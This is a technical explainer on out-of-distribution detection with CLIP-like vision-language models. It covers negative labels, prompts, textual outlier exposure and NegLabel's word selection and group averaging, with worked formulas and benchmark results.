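# Negative labels and negative prompts for outlier detection with vision-language models

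## How does a vision-language model judge whether an image belongs to any known class?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A dog-breed classifier given a photograph of a teapot still returns a breed, sometimes with high confidence, because its list contains only breeds. The classes on the list are the known classes, which much of the literature calls in-distribution (ID). An image that belongs to none of them is an outlier, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying and rejecting outliers. The response to a rejection depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a human for help, moving to a safe state, or making no prediction.

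Most detectors used to work from images alone. Vision-language models learn from images and their captions, so a detector that uses one can also use the class names. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* and found that nearly all of it relies on one model, CLIP.

### CLIP and classification by name

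CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the task was to pick an image's true caption out of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

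Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. For an image $x$ and a text $t_i$, with image encoder $I$ and text encoder $T$, it is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert\,\lVert T(t_i)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A vision-language model can classify images using only the class names, without example images. Each class name goes into a template such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder processes the resulting texts (the prompts), and each image is assigned to the class whose prompt is most similar to it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, OpenAI matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that model. The wording of the prompts affects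 the results, and finding a good template sometimes takes trial and error.

The similarities between images and texts fall in a narrow band. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts a matching image and text at around 0.3 and a mismatched pair at around 0.1. Part of the reason is probably what Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the modality gap, in which CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the shared space and its text vectors another. They traced the gap to how the two networks are initialized and to contrastive training, which preserves it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also describes the two kinds of vector as comparable by cosine similarity but not mixed together. A detector therefore has to work with differences of a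 few hundredths.

To turn similarities into something like probabilities, one applies a softmax:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the temperature. A small temperature magnifies small differences between the class scores, and a large one shrinks them. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows.

### What counts as an outlier, and how to score a detector

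In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) define outliers for CLIP by the task. The user names the known classes, and everything else is an outlier. If the user lists only dog breeds, a teapot is an outlier, even though CLIP may well have trained on thousands of teapots. For an ordinary classifier, an outlier is roughly an image unlike the training data, but that definition makes little sense for CLIP because its training data cover an enormous range of things.

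A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image and accepts the image as known if $S(x)$ is at least the threshold $\gamma$. By convention, researchers set $\gamma$ so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class images. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of outliers the detector also accepts, so lower is better. An FPR95 of 43% means that the detector accepts 43 of every 100 outliers as known.

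AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95, because FPR95 is measured at a single threshold.

Most papers report both numbers on the same test, from Huang and Li's *MOS* (2021). Earlier work had mostly used small, blurry images with few classes, and Huang and Li showed why good results there might not carry over. They varied the number of known classes for the common baseline, which scores an image by a trained classifier's highest softmax probability. The baseline's FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

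Their test takes ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as the known classes. The outliers come from four other collections:

- iNaturalist, photographs of living things, from which they chose 110 plant classes;
- SUN, a database of scenes, from which they chose 50 nature-related ones such as forest and iceberg;
- Places, another scene database, also with 50 chosen classes;
- Textures, close-ups of patterns, which they used whole.

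Huang and Li picked classes that do not appear in ImageNet-1k, but photographs of those classes can still contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of several outlier sets, and in Places they found an object from a known class in 59.5% of the images they could judge. Some chosen classes overlap directly with known ones, such as hayfield, since hay is an ImageNet class. In other images the known object is in the background. The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector recognises the object and accepts the image, so even a perfect detector could not reach an FPR95 of 0%.

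### How much data a detector may use

Detectors also differ in how many training images of the known classes they use, and comparisons that ignore this are unfair. A zero-shot detector uses the names of the known classes but no images of them. A few-shot detector uses a few labelled images of each class, usually 1 to 16. A fully fine-tuned detector adjusts some or all of the model's weights using the whole training set, which for ImageNet-1k means more than a thousand images per class.

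Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, argue for few-shot training as a middle way between zero-shot detection and full fine-tuning. They argue that a zero-shot detector may suffer from a mismatch between CLIP's training data and the task's images, while full fine-tuning may damage the broad knowledge that made CLIP useful.

The boundaries are also a matter of convention. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues count a method as zero-shot even if it trains on other data, as long as it uses no images of the known classes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, object that classifying methods only by their use of known-class images ignores any text about the outliers that a method is given.

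### Outlier exposure

An older remedy for overconfidence is to show the classifier some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the approach its name. They gathered an auxiliary set of outlier images, separate from the outliers in the test, and fine-tuned a classifier $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big]$$

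The first term is the usual loss for classifying known-class images from $D_{\text{in}}$ correctly. In the second, $H$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's prediction on an auxiliary outlier. It is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, so training lowers the confidence on outliers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. With CIFAR-10 (ten classes of tiny pictures) as the known classes, AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and with a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures it rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. The effect carried over to unfamiliar kinds of outlier: a house-number classifier that had trained against natural photographs became better at rejecting emojis. Real variety seems to matter, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as the outliers, the classifier memorised the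 distortion and detected new outliers no better than before. (Their FPR95 figures are not comparable with those of the CLIP papers. They treat outliers as the positive class, so theirs is the share of known-class images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers.)

This approach requires collecting auxiliary images. With CLIP, words might serve the same purpose, but the natural baseline uses no information about outliers.

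### Maximum Concept Matching

That baseline is Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is zero-shot. Encode one prompt per known class ("this is a photo of a ..."), compute the image's similarity to each, apply the softmax, and keep the largest value:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

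If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the image and labels it with the most similar class.

A temperature of 1 looks odd at first. The similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the softmax comes out almost flat. With 100 known classes a perfectly flat softmax would give each class 0.010, and in one of the experiments the threshold sat at about 0.011. As a probability that is absurd. As a way of ranking images it works, and a little algebra shows why. When the differences between similarities are small compared with the temperature,

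$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max}(x) - \bar{s}(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the image's highest similarity and $\bar{s}$ is its average similarity over all the known classes. So MCM at temperature 1 ranks images by how far the best match stands out from the average match. Raising the temperature further shrinks every score towards $1/K$ but hardly changes the order, which fits the finding that any temperature from 0.5 to 100 performs about equally well.

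Ming and colleagues also tried thresholding the highest similarity directly, without the softmax. This works when the known classes all come from one narrow domain, such as cars, food or pets. With car models as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 0.07% without the softmax and 0.08% with it. Having few classes is not enough by itself, since dropping the softmax raised the average FPR95 from 2.60% to 13.93% on 20 assorted ImageNet classes, from sailboats to newts. On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 rose to 69.08% and AUROC fell to 83.59%. They suggest that outliers tend to be about equally similar to all the known classes, while a known-class image has one match that stands out. With 1,000 classes, the highest similarities of outliers and known-class images overlap heavily, and the margin over the average is more informative.

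They also prove a version of this. Suppose that, for every outlier, the second-highest similarity $s_2$ exceeds the classes below the top one by less than $\delta$ on average. The inequality $e^x \ge 1 + x$ then shows that an outlier can pass the softmax threshold $\gamma$ only if its highest similarity clears a bar that depends on $s_2$, $\delta$ and the temperature. If that bar is higher than the threshold $\gamma_0$ for raw similarities, every outlier that passes with the softmax would also have passed without it, so the softmax can only help. The condition is that the temperature exceeds

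$$\frac{\gamma\,(K-1)\,(\gamma_0 + \delta - s_2)}{K\gamma - 1}$$

With 100 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist as outliers, they read $\gamma_0 \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_2 \approx 0.23$ and $\gamma \approx 0.011$ off their plots. These values give a bound of about 0.65, which is below 1. However, the bound is sensitive to the threshold because its denominator is only 0.1. If the threshold were 0.0105 instead of 0.011, the bound would be about 1.25 and the guarantee would not cover a temperature of 1. Better evidence is that the softmax cut FPR95 by 22.6 points in that experiment.

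The table gives MCM's results on the standard ImageNet test. The image encoder is ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer that splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most later papers also use this encoder. The results are from Ming and colleagues, the set sizes are from Huang and Li, and the shares of images with a known-class object are from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who did not examine SUN.

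| Outlier set | Images | Contain a known-class object | MCM FPR95 | MCM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 2.5% | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 10,000 | no figure | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 10,000 | 59.5% | 44.69% | 89.77% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6% | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| Average | | | 42.74% | 90.77% |

Other groups get slightly different averages for the same method. Miyai and colleagues reproduced it for the LoCoOp paper with an FPR95 of 42.82% and an AUROC of 90.76%, while Jiang and colleagues report 43.93% and 90.82%. A difference of about one point in FPR95 between two papers therefore means little. Later methods try to beat an FPR95 of about 43% and an AUROC of about 90.8%.

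The Places result is somewhat suspect. If roughly 60% of the Places images contain a known object, a detector that accepted exactly those images would have an FPR95 near 60%, worse than MCM's 44.69%. The iNaturalist data is much cleaner, but MCM still accepts almost a third of its outliers.

Simple changes removed some of the remaining error. Using a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) lowered the average FPR95 to 38.17%, and averaging the text vectors of five differently worded prompts per class lowered it to 35.23%.

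### What a softmax over known classes leaves out

Neither measure touches a more basic limitation. Take a detector with two known classes and an outlier whose similarities to them are 0.22 and 0.20. Both are mediocre matches. At a temperature of 0.01, which Jiang and colleagues use for their own method, the softmax gives the first class

$$\frac{e^{22}}{e^{22} + e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

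The softmax gives 88% to a class the image does not belong to. It depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so a member of the first class, with similarities of 0.32 and 0.30, would also get 88%. A temperature of 1 lowers both probabilities to 50.5%, and no choice of temperature or threshold can separate the two images. With 1,000 known classes an exact tie like this is less likely, but the softmax still only compares the known classes with each other.

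If we add a third text, the name of something outside the known classes, and the outlier's similarity to it is 0.27, then at a temperature of 0.01 the new name gets more than 99% of the probability, and the first class drops from 88% to 0.7%. The image and the encoders are the same, but the probabilities change because the outlier matches the new name better than it matches either class name.

OpenAI reported this effect earlier, when it announced CLIP. When the labels included race categories and offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", the model put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to about 8.7%.

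Negative labels, which are extra class names, and negative prompts, which stand for "not this class", apply the same trick deliberately. Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, adds ten thousand names. The extra text has to match the image well enough. In the example above, a name with a similarity of 0.15 would have left the first class at 88%. Someone also has to choose the names before knowing what the outliers will be.

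## Can the name of an outlier class replace outlier images?

The obvious names to add are those of the actual outlier classes. If the outliers will be ships and frogs, one can add "ship" and "frog" to the list and check whether CLIP prefers them to the known classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* and described it as a very weak form of outlier exposure, since it needs the names of the outlier classes but no images of them. They also tested exposure to a few outlier images, but on a different model.

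### Candidate labels

Take $K$ known names and $O$ outlier names, compute the image's similarity to all of them, and apply one softmax to the whole list. The score is the share of probability that goes to the known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+O} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The method needs no training. It sums the probabilities of the known classes, so if CLIP splits probability between two similar ones, such as wolf and fox, both count towards treating the image as known.

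Their hardest test used CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes, including many mammals and vehicles) as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. CIFAR-10 includes cats, dogs, deer and trucks, so its images are near outliers, which closely resemble some known classes. The table gives AUROC with and without the outlier names.

| Known classes | Outliers | Known names only | Outlier names added |
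|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90% | 99.95% |

For the house numbers, the only added name was "number". The two figures of 94.68% are one result. Both rows use the same 110 names, and swapping the known classes with the outliers turns every score $S$ into $1-S$, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

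### A few outlier images

For the test with images, Fort and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, then trained a linear classifier on its vectors, with the outlier classes as extra classes. AUROC was 98.70% with one image per outlier class (ten images in all) and 99.46% with ten per class.

The gap between 98.70% with pictures and 94.68% with names partly reflects differences between the models. The fine-tuned model had trained on the labelled CIFAR-100 images and already reached 96.23% with no outliers, using a score based on the distance to the nearest cluster of known images. The ten pictures added about 2.5 points to that, while the ten names added 25 points to a much lower starting score. Without fine-tuning, one picture per class gave 88.73% and ten gave 95.73%, so the result with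 names falls between the two. But the two networks also had different pretraining, so a fair comparison would test names and pictures on the same network.

Park, Mok and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors for 20 ImageNet classes and tested it on 10 other ImageNet classes. For outlier exposure they used Textures, Places, SUN or iNaturalist, either as 5,640 to 10,000 images or as 47 to 110 class names. These were not the classes in the test, so the names did not reveal the test classes. FPR95 was 21.49% without outliers, and averaged 24.55% with images and 16.10% with names.

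The image results varied widely around their average, from 13.60% with Places to 36.20% with iNaturalist, while the name results stayed between 13.40% and 19.60%. Places images beat Places names, so the main advantage of names here was that a bad choice of dataset did less harm. Training also used 300 passes over the data for names and 25 for images, to make up for the difference in size. I think this is decent evidence that names can replace images on one small task.

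### The true names as an oracle

Jiang and colleagues later ran the candidate-label method on the standard ImageNet test, adding the true names of the outlier classes. The table shows FPR95, with their own run of MCM for comparison.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, known names only | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
| True outlier names, temperature 1 | 7.73% | 75.54% | 86.14% | 87.39% | 64.20% |
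| True outlier names, temperature 0.01 | 1.47% | 7.11% | 25.32% | 24.88% | 14.69% |

At a temperature of 0.01, the result was better than any Jiang and colleagues knew of on this test, including those from detectors trained on images. At a temperature of 1, which they say the original implementation used, the detector with the correct names did worse than MCM, which uses no outlier names.

The reason is in the sum. With the same approximation as for MCM, the score is

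$$S(x) \approx \frac{K}{K+O}\left(1 + \frac{O}{K+O}\cdot\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{known}}(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{outlier}}(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the two lists. So at temperature 1 the detector compares the average similarity to known names with the average similarity to outlier names. A photograph of an iceberg matches "iceberg" well and most other scene names badly, and the one good match gets lost in the average. MCM survives a temperature of 1 because it keeps only the best match in its numerator. At 0.01 the best few matches decide the score. iNaturalist is probably the exception at temperature 1 because its outlier names are all plants, so a photograph of one plant is fairly similar to the whole list.

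The 14.69% is an oracle result because the detector is given the classes the outliers will come from, which nobody would normally know in use. It is still a rough guide to how well this encoder can detect outliers using words. Even with the right names, the detector misses about a quarter of the Places and Textures images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some of those images contain a known object, so not all of the remaining error is due to CLIP.

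In some applications, people can name the likely outliers but have no pictures of them, which is the case Fort and colleagues had in mind. A milder version of the problem arises with any long word list, because the list may contain the outliers' names. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the list is large enough, and compare it to testing a vision-language model on tasks whose subject matter may have appeared in its training data.

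### Guessing the names from the image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, objected that a ready list of outlier names is unrealistic, and built a detector that guesses names for each image. They called it ZOC. It works as follows:

1. A text decoder on top of CLIP's image encoder writes a caption for the image. The decoder learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.
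2. At each position in the caption, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words instead of only the best one, because a varied set of words is more useful here than a good sentence.
3. These words join the known names in one softmax, and the known probabilities are summed as before.

The guesses don't have to be exact. In one example, the words generated for an image of a boat don't include "boat", but some of them still match the image better than the known names do. On five small benchmarks with 4 to 20 known classes, ZOC's AUROC averaged 91.0%, against 87.3% for the highest softmax probability over the known names alone.

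It did badly with 1,000 known classes. Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 85.19% on the standard ImageNet test, roughly twice MCM's. They give two reasons. One is that the captioner also describes known-class images, and an accurate description tends to consist of synonyms or near-synonyms of the class name, which then count as evidence that the image is an outlier. Esmaeilpour and colleagues had already seen this on a small scale, when the generated word "coffee" made a photograph of the known class "espresso" look like an outlier. This will happen more often as the number of known classes grows.

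The other reason is vocabulary, since a captioner trained on COCO has trouble naming things that COCO's captions don't mention. This is a fair criticism of the original ZOC, but I doubt it explains much of the 85.19%, and the synonym problem seems the more likely cause. For that run, Jiang and colleagues replaced the captioner with LLaVA, a much more capable model that answers questions about images, and used ChatGPT to remove words too close to ImageNet's class names. Deleting only exact class names would not have worked, because LLaVA tended to write "dog" where the class was "Alaskan Malamute".

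Most later methods choose the list of names before seeing any image. NegLabel takes its names from a dictionary, while other methods generate them with a language model. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) condenses a large set of outlier names into a small set of prototype vectors.

### Training on text

Names can also serve as training data. In the full version of their method, Park and colleagues keep CLIP frozen and train a linear classifier $f$ on its vectors, with almost the same loss as in the original outlier exposure, but with texts as the outliers. They tried three kinds of text:

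- single words that ZOC's captioner retrieves from known-class images, after removing the class names;
- descriptions of the known classes by GPT-3, without the class name, such as "blue eyes" for a Siamese cat;
- captions of known-class images by the captioning model BLIP-2, keeping only a selected 15%.

The justification for using a description of a known class as an outlier, which sounds counterintuitive, is that CLIP retrieves images that look quite unlike the class when given the description without the name. The text is therefore close to the known class without matching it, which is where the boundary is meant to go.

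Captions did best on the standard ImageNet test, with an FPR95 of 58.21% and an AUROC of 85.88%. Without outlier texts, the same classifier had an FPR95 of 93.87% and an AUROC barely above chance. Captions also beat the original outlier exposure with images, which had an FPR95 of 73.80%, although that figure comes from another paper and a different type of network. However, MCM does better than the caption-trained classifier, with an FPR95 of about 43% from the same CLIP encoder and no training. Training with textual outliers also requires images of the known classes, so it is not zero-shot.

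Lee, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data*, removed the images altogether. Their method, Hassle-Free Textual Training (HFTT), keeps the text vectors $t_i$ of the known names and adds ten trainable vectors $w_j$ in CLIP's shared space. For any input with vector $z$, whether text or image, the probability of being an outlier is

$$p(z) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z\cdot w_j/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z\cdot t_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z\cdot w_j/\tau}}$$

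This is the candidate-label score turned round, with learned vectors in place of outlier names. To train them, Lee and colleagues put about 370,000 English words into prompts such as "This is a photo of a ..." and treat the result as a substitute for every image the detector might meet. With their default settings the loss is

$$\sum_{z \in B_{\text{known}}} -\log\big(1-p(z)\big) \;+\; \sum_{z \in B_{\text{all}}} \beta(z)\,\big(-\log p(z)\big), \qquad \beta(z) \propto 1-p(z)$$

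$B_{\text{known}}$ is a batch of prompts with known names, and $B_{\text{all}}$ is a batch from the whole word list. The weight $\beta$ concentrates training on words that the detector currently takes for known classes. Some of those words do name known classes, since the list is unfiltered, and the first term pulls them back toward the known classes. Removing as many of them as possible hardly changed the average FPR95 over five outlier sets, which was 40.89% with the cleaned list and 40.69% without cleaning.

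Training HFTT takes less than two minutes on one graphics card. On the standard ImageNet test, HFTT had an FPR95 of 33.33% and an AUROC of 91.76%, compared with 41.25% and 89.86% for MCM in the same comparison. NegLabel, which needs no training, has an FPR95 of 25.40%. The temperature is critical, as it is with candidate labels. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 lowered HFTT's AUROC over the five sets to 46.34%, slightly worse than guessing.

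### Why text vectors can stand in for image vectors

It isn't obvious that any of this should work, since CLIP keeps text and image vectors in separate regions. Lee and colleagues offer a simplified argument. Let $u_-$ and $u_+$ be the average vectors of known and outlier texts, and $v_-$ and $v_+$ the averages for the corresponding images. Assume that outlier texts are on average more similar to outlier images than to known ones, and the reverse for known texts:

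$$u_+\!\cdot v_+ > u_+\!\cdot v_- \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_-\!\cdot v_- > u_-\!\cdot v_+$$

If the two groups of texts are also equally spread out, the best direction for separating them under a squared loss is $\theta = (u_+ - u_-)/\lVert u_+ - u_-\rVert$. Applying this direction to the images gives

$$\theta\cdot v_+ - \theta\cdot v_- = \frac{(u_+\!\cdot v_+ - u_+\!\cdot v_-) + (u_-\!\cdot v_- - u_-\!\cdot v_+)}{\lVert u_+ - u_-\rVert} > 0$$

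Both brackets are positive by assumption. The average outlier image therefore scores higher than the average known image, although only texts determined $\theta$.

Lee and colleagues state a stronger result, that the known average is below zero and the outlier average is above it. This does not follow from their assumptions. Suppose outlier texts have a similarity of 0.2 to outlier images and 0.1 to known images, while known texts have a similarity of 0.3 to outlier images and 0.4 to known images. Both assumptions hold, and the outlier average is still higher than the known average, but both are negative, so a cut-off at zero does not separate them. This matters little in practice because people set the threshold on known-class images.

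The same algebra may explain why the modality gap need not prevent detection. If every image vector were its text vector plus one fixed offset, the offset would add the same amount to every image's score and leave the ranking unchanged. This reasoning works for HFTT because its training data are all text. Park and colleagues train with images as the known examples and texts as the outliers, so a classifier could lower the loss by learning to tell text from images. They add random noise to the text vectors to reduce the gap.

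The argument is about averages, and it gives little reason to expect good detection when known and outlier classes are close together. On NINCO, a set of outliers that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for known objects, HFTT's FPR95 was 70.15%, hardly better than MCM's 73.26%. With a larger CLIP model, HFTT was slightly worse than MCM. When Park and colleagues used 100 bird species as known classes and other bird species as outliers, none of their three kinds of text brought FPR95 below 80%.

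The form of the text matters too. Lee and colleagues replaced the word list with real captions from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and FPR95 got worse on four of the five outlier sets, rising from 19.24% to 57.15% on SUN. They don't explain why, but the trained vectors may have captured the difference between short prompts and web captions instead of the difference in subject.

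Text training also depends on what CLIP has already learned, though it can sometimes make better use of it than class names alone. With seven skin diseases as the known classes, MCM accepted 95.44% of the outliers from PathVQA, a set of pathology images, and HFTT accepted 22.58%. Adapting HFTT's word list to medicine and adding descriptions of the diseases reduced its rate to 6.24%. But the experiment did not test telling a listed skin disease from an unlisted one, which is much harder than telling a skin lesion from a pathology image.

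## How does NegLabel choose and use thousands of negative labels?

NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, needs no training, captioner or advance knowledge of the outliers. It reuses the candidate-label score, which is one softmax over the known names and some added names, and takes the added names from a dictionary. Many dictionary words describe the known classes, so they have to be removed. Adding ten thousand names also makes it more likely that an image of a known class will match one of them by accident.

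### Choosing the words

NegLabel takes its candidate labels from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Jiang and colleagues keep only the nouns and adjectives, which leaves tens of thousands of candidates. They drop the other words because most either have a related noun or adjective or don't stand for anything specific.

A good negative label is more similar to outliers than to known-class images. A zero-shot detector has no images for checking this, so the selection works from text alone. CLIP's training pulls images towards their captions, which suggests that a word far from the known names will also be far from the known images. The steps are:

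1. Put every known name and every candidate word into the same template, "The nice ...", and encode them all.
2. For each candidate, compute the distance to every known name. The distance is the cosine similarity with its sign reversed.
3. Take the 5th percentile of those distances as the candidate's distance to the whole list.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances.

For a candidate $\tilde t_j$ and known names $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the third step is

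$$d_j = \mathrm{percentile}_{5}\,\big\{-\cos\big(T(\tilde t_j),\, T(t_i)\big)\big\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

With the 1,000 ImageNet names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest name.

Jiang and colleagues use the 5th percentile of a candidate's distances to the known names rather than the minimum, which is the distance to the nearest name. A few known names lie in odd places in CLIP's text space, and with the minimum, just one of them could rule out a good candidate. Suppose word A has a similarity of 0.9 to one known name and at most 0.5 to all the others, while word B has a similarity of 0.7 to sixty known names. B ranks higher by the minimum, but A ranks higher by the 5th percentile.

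The drawback of that tolerance is that Word A may be a synonym of the one name it is so close to, in which case images of that class will match Word A. This problem mostly disappears with a short list of known classes, since the 5th percentile of ten distances is the minimum or very near it.

On the standard ImageNet test, the percentile does slightly better than the minimum, with an average FPR95 of 25.40% against 26.81%. Most of the difference comes from Textures. The exact percentile hardly matters, because every percentile tested from the 2nd to the 55th came within 0.3 points of the best result.

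Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, object to comparing candidate labels with class names. CLIP's training compares images with texts, and a candidate can be far from a class name but still resemble that class's images. When they instead measured each candidate's distance to the average vector of 16 training images per class, FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 24.12%. *TINS* (2026) also selects its labels this way. Text distance seems to be a decent substitute, since using images improves FPR95 by only 1.3 points and requires pictures of every known class.

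### Scoring an image

Apart from its use of groups, NegLabel uses the candidate-label score unchanged. This score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known names, with the 10,000 negative labels as the added names and a temperature of 0.01. A toy case with two known names and three negative labels shows how much the small temperature affects the score.

| Image | Similarity to known names | Similarity to negative labels | Score at 0.01 | Score at 1 |
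|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Outlier | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For the known-class image at 0.01, the score is

$$\frac{e^{26}+e^{20}}{e^{26}+e^{20}+e^{22}+e^{18}+e^{15}} = \frac{1.0025}{1.0025+0.0187} \approx 0.98$$

The highest similarity to a known name exceeds the highest similarity to a negative label by 0.04. At a temperature of 0.01, the exponential turns this difference into a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. At a temperature of 1, the factor is only 1.04, so all five terms are nearly equal and the score is close to 2/5, the proportion of labels that are known names.

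The value doesn't need fine adjustment. The average FPR95 on the ImageNet test stayed between 25.24% and 27.59% for values from 0.001 to about 0.016, and was lowest at 0.0063 rather than at the default.

As with candidate labels, summing over all the known names helps when CLIP confuses related classes. For example, CLIP ranks "great white shark" first for an ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume, and it does not clearly separate husky from Alaskan malamute. All three are known classes, so the image still counts as known when their scores are summed.

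Jiang and colleagues compared several forms of the score, without grouping:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax share of all known names (NegLabel) | 28.19% | 93.76% |
| Softmax share of the best known name | 27.48% | 93.46% |
| Best known similarity, divided by the sum of all similarities | 30.87% | 92.98% |
| Sum of known similarities, divided by the sum of all similarities | 68.26% | 80.21% |
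| Share of known names among all names with a similarity of at least 0.25 | 40.53% | 90.07% |

They conclude that the sum works better than the best name, but in these results it is 0.3 points better in AUROC and 0.7 points worse in FPR95. The sum may be more useful where CLIP classifies badly. With black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes as the known images, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 27.42% and MCM's was 70.13%, although the two methods differ in more than the sum.

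In the rows without an exponential, dividing one plain sum by another gives an FPR95 of 68.26%, because it compares average similarities, as the candidate-label score does at a temperature of 1. Putting only the best known similarity in the numerator lowers FPR95 to 30.87%. The denominator then works as an average over 11,000 names, so the score measures how far the best known match stands out from the image's typical match, much as MCM does with a shorter list. Keeping the good matches from being averaged away seems to matter most, and the exponential is one way to do that.

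### Averaging over groups

To deal with accidental matches, NegLabel's last step splits the 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups of 100, computes a score for each group together with all the known names, and averages the 100 scores. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this average as an estimate of the expected score against a small random sample of negative labels.

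Jiang and colleagues explain the gain as a reduction in noise: an accidental match can spoil only its own group. A little algebra makes this more precise. For group $b$, let $r_b$ be the sum of the exponentials for its negative labels divided by the sum for the known names. Then

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} \frac{1}{1+r_b}$$

while one softmax over everything gives $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the total of all the $r_b$. If an image matches the negative labels equally well in every group, each $r_b$ is $r/100$ and the grouped score is $1/(1+r/100)$. The numbers are different, but the order of such images is the same as before. Grouping can only change the ranking when images differ in how unevenly their matches are spread.

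Two images with $r = 4$ both score 0.20 under a single softmax. If the first image's match is spread evenly over the groups, its grouped score is $1/1.04 \approx 0.96$. If the second image's match comes entirely from one label, 99 groups score 1 and one scores 0.20, for an average of 0.992. Because $1/(1+r)$ is convex, an uneven match never scores lower than an even one with the same total. In effect, grouping discounts a single strong match as a likely accident and counts matches across many groups as evidence of an outlier.

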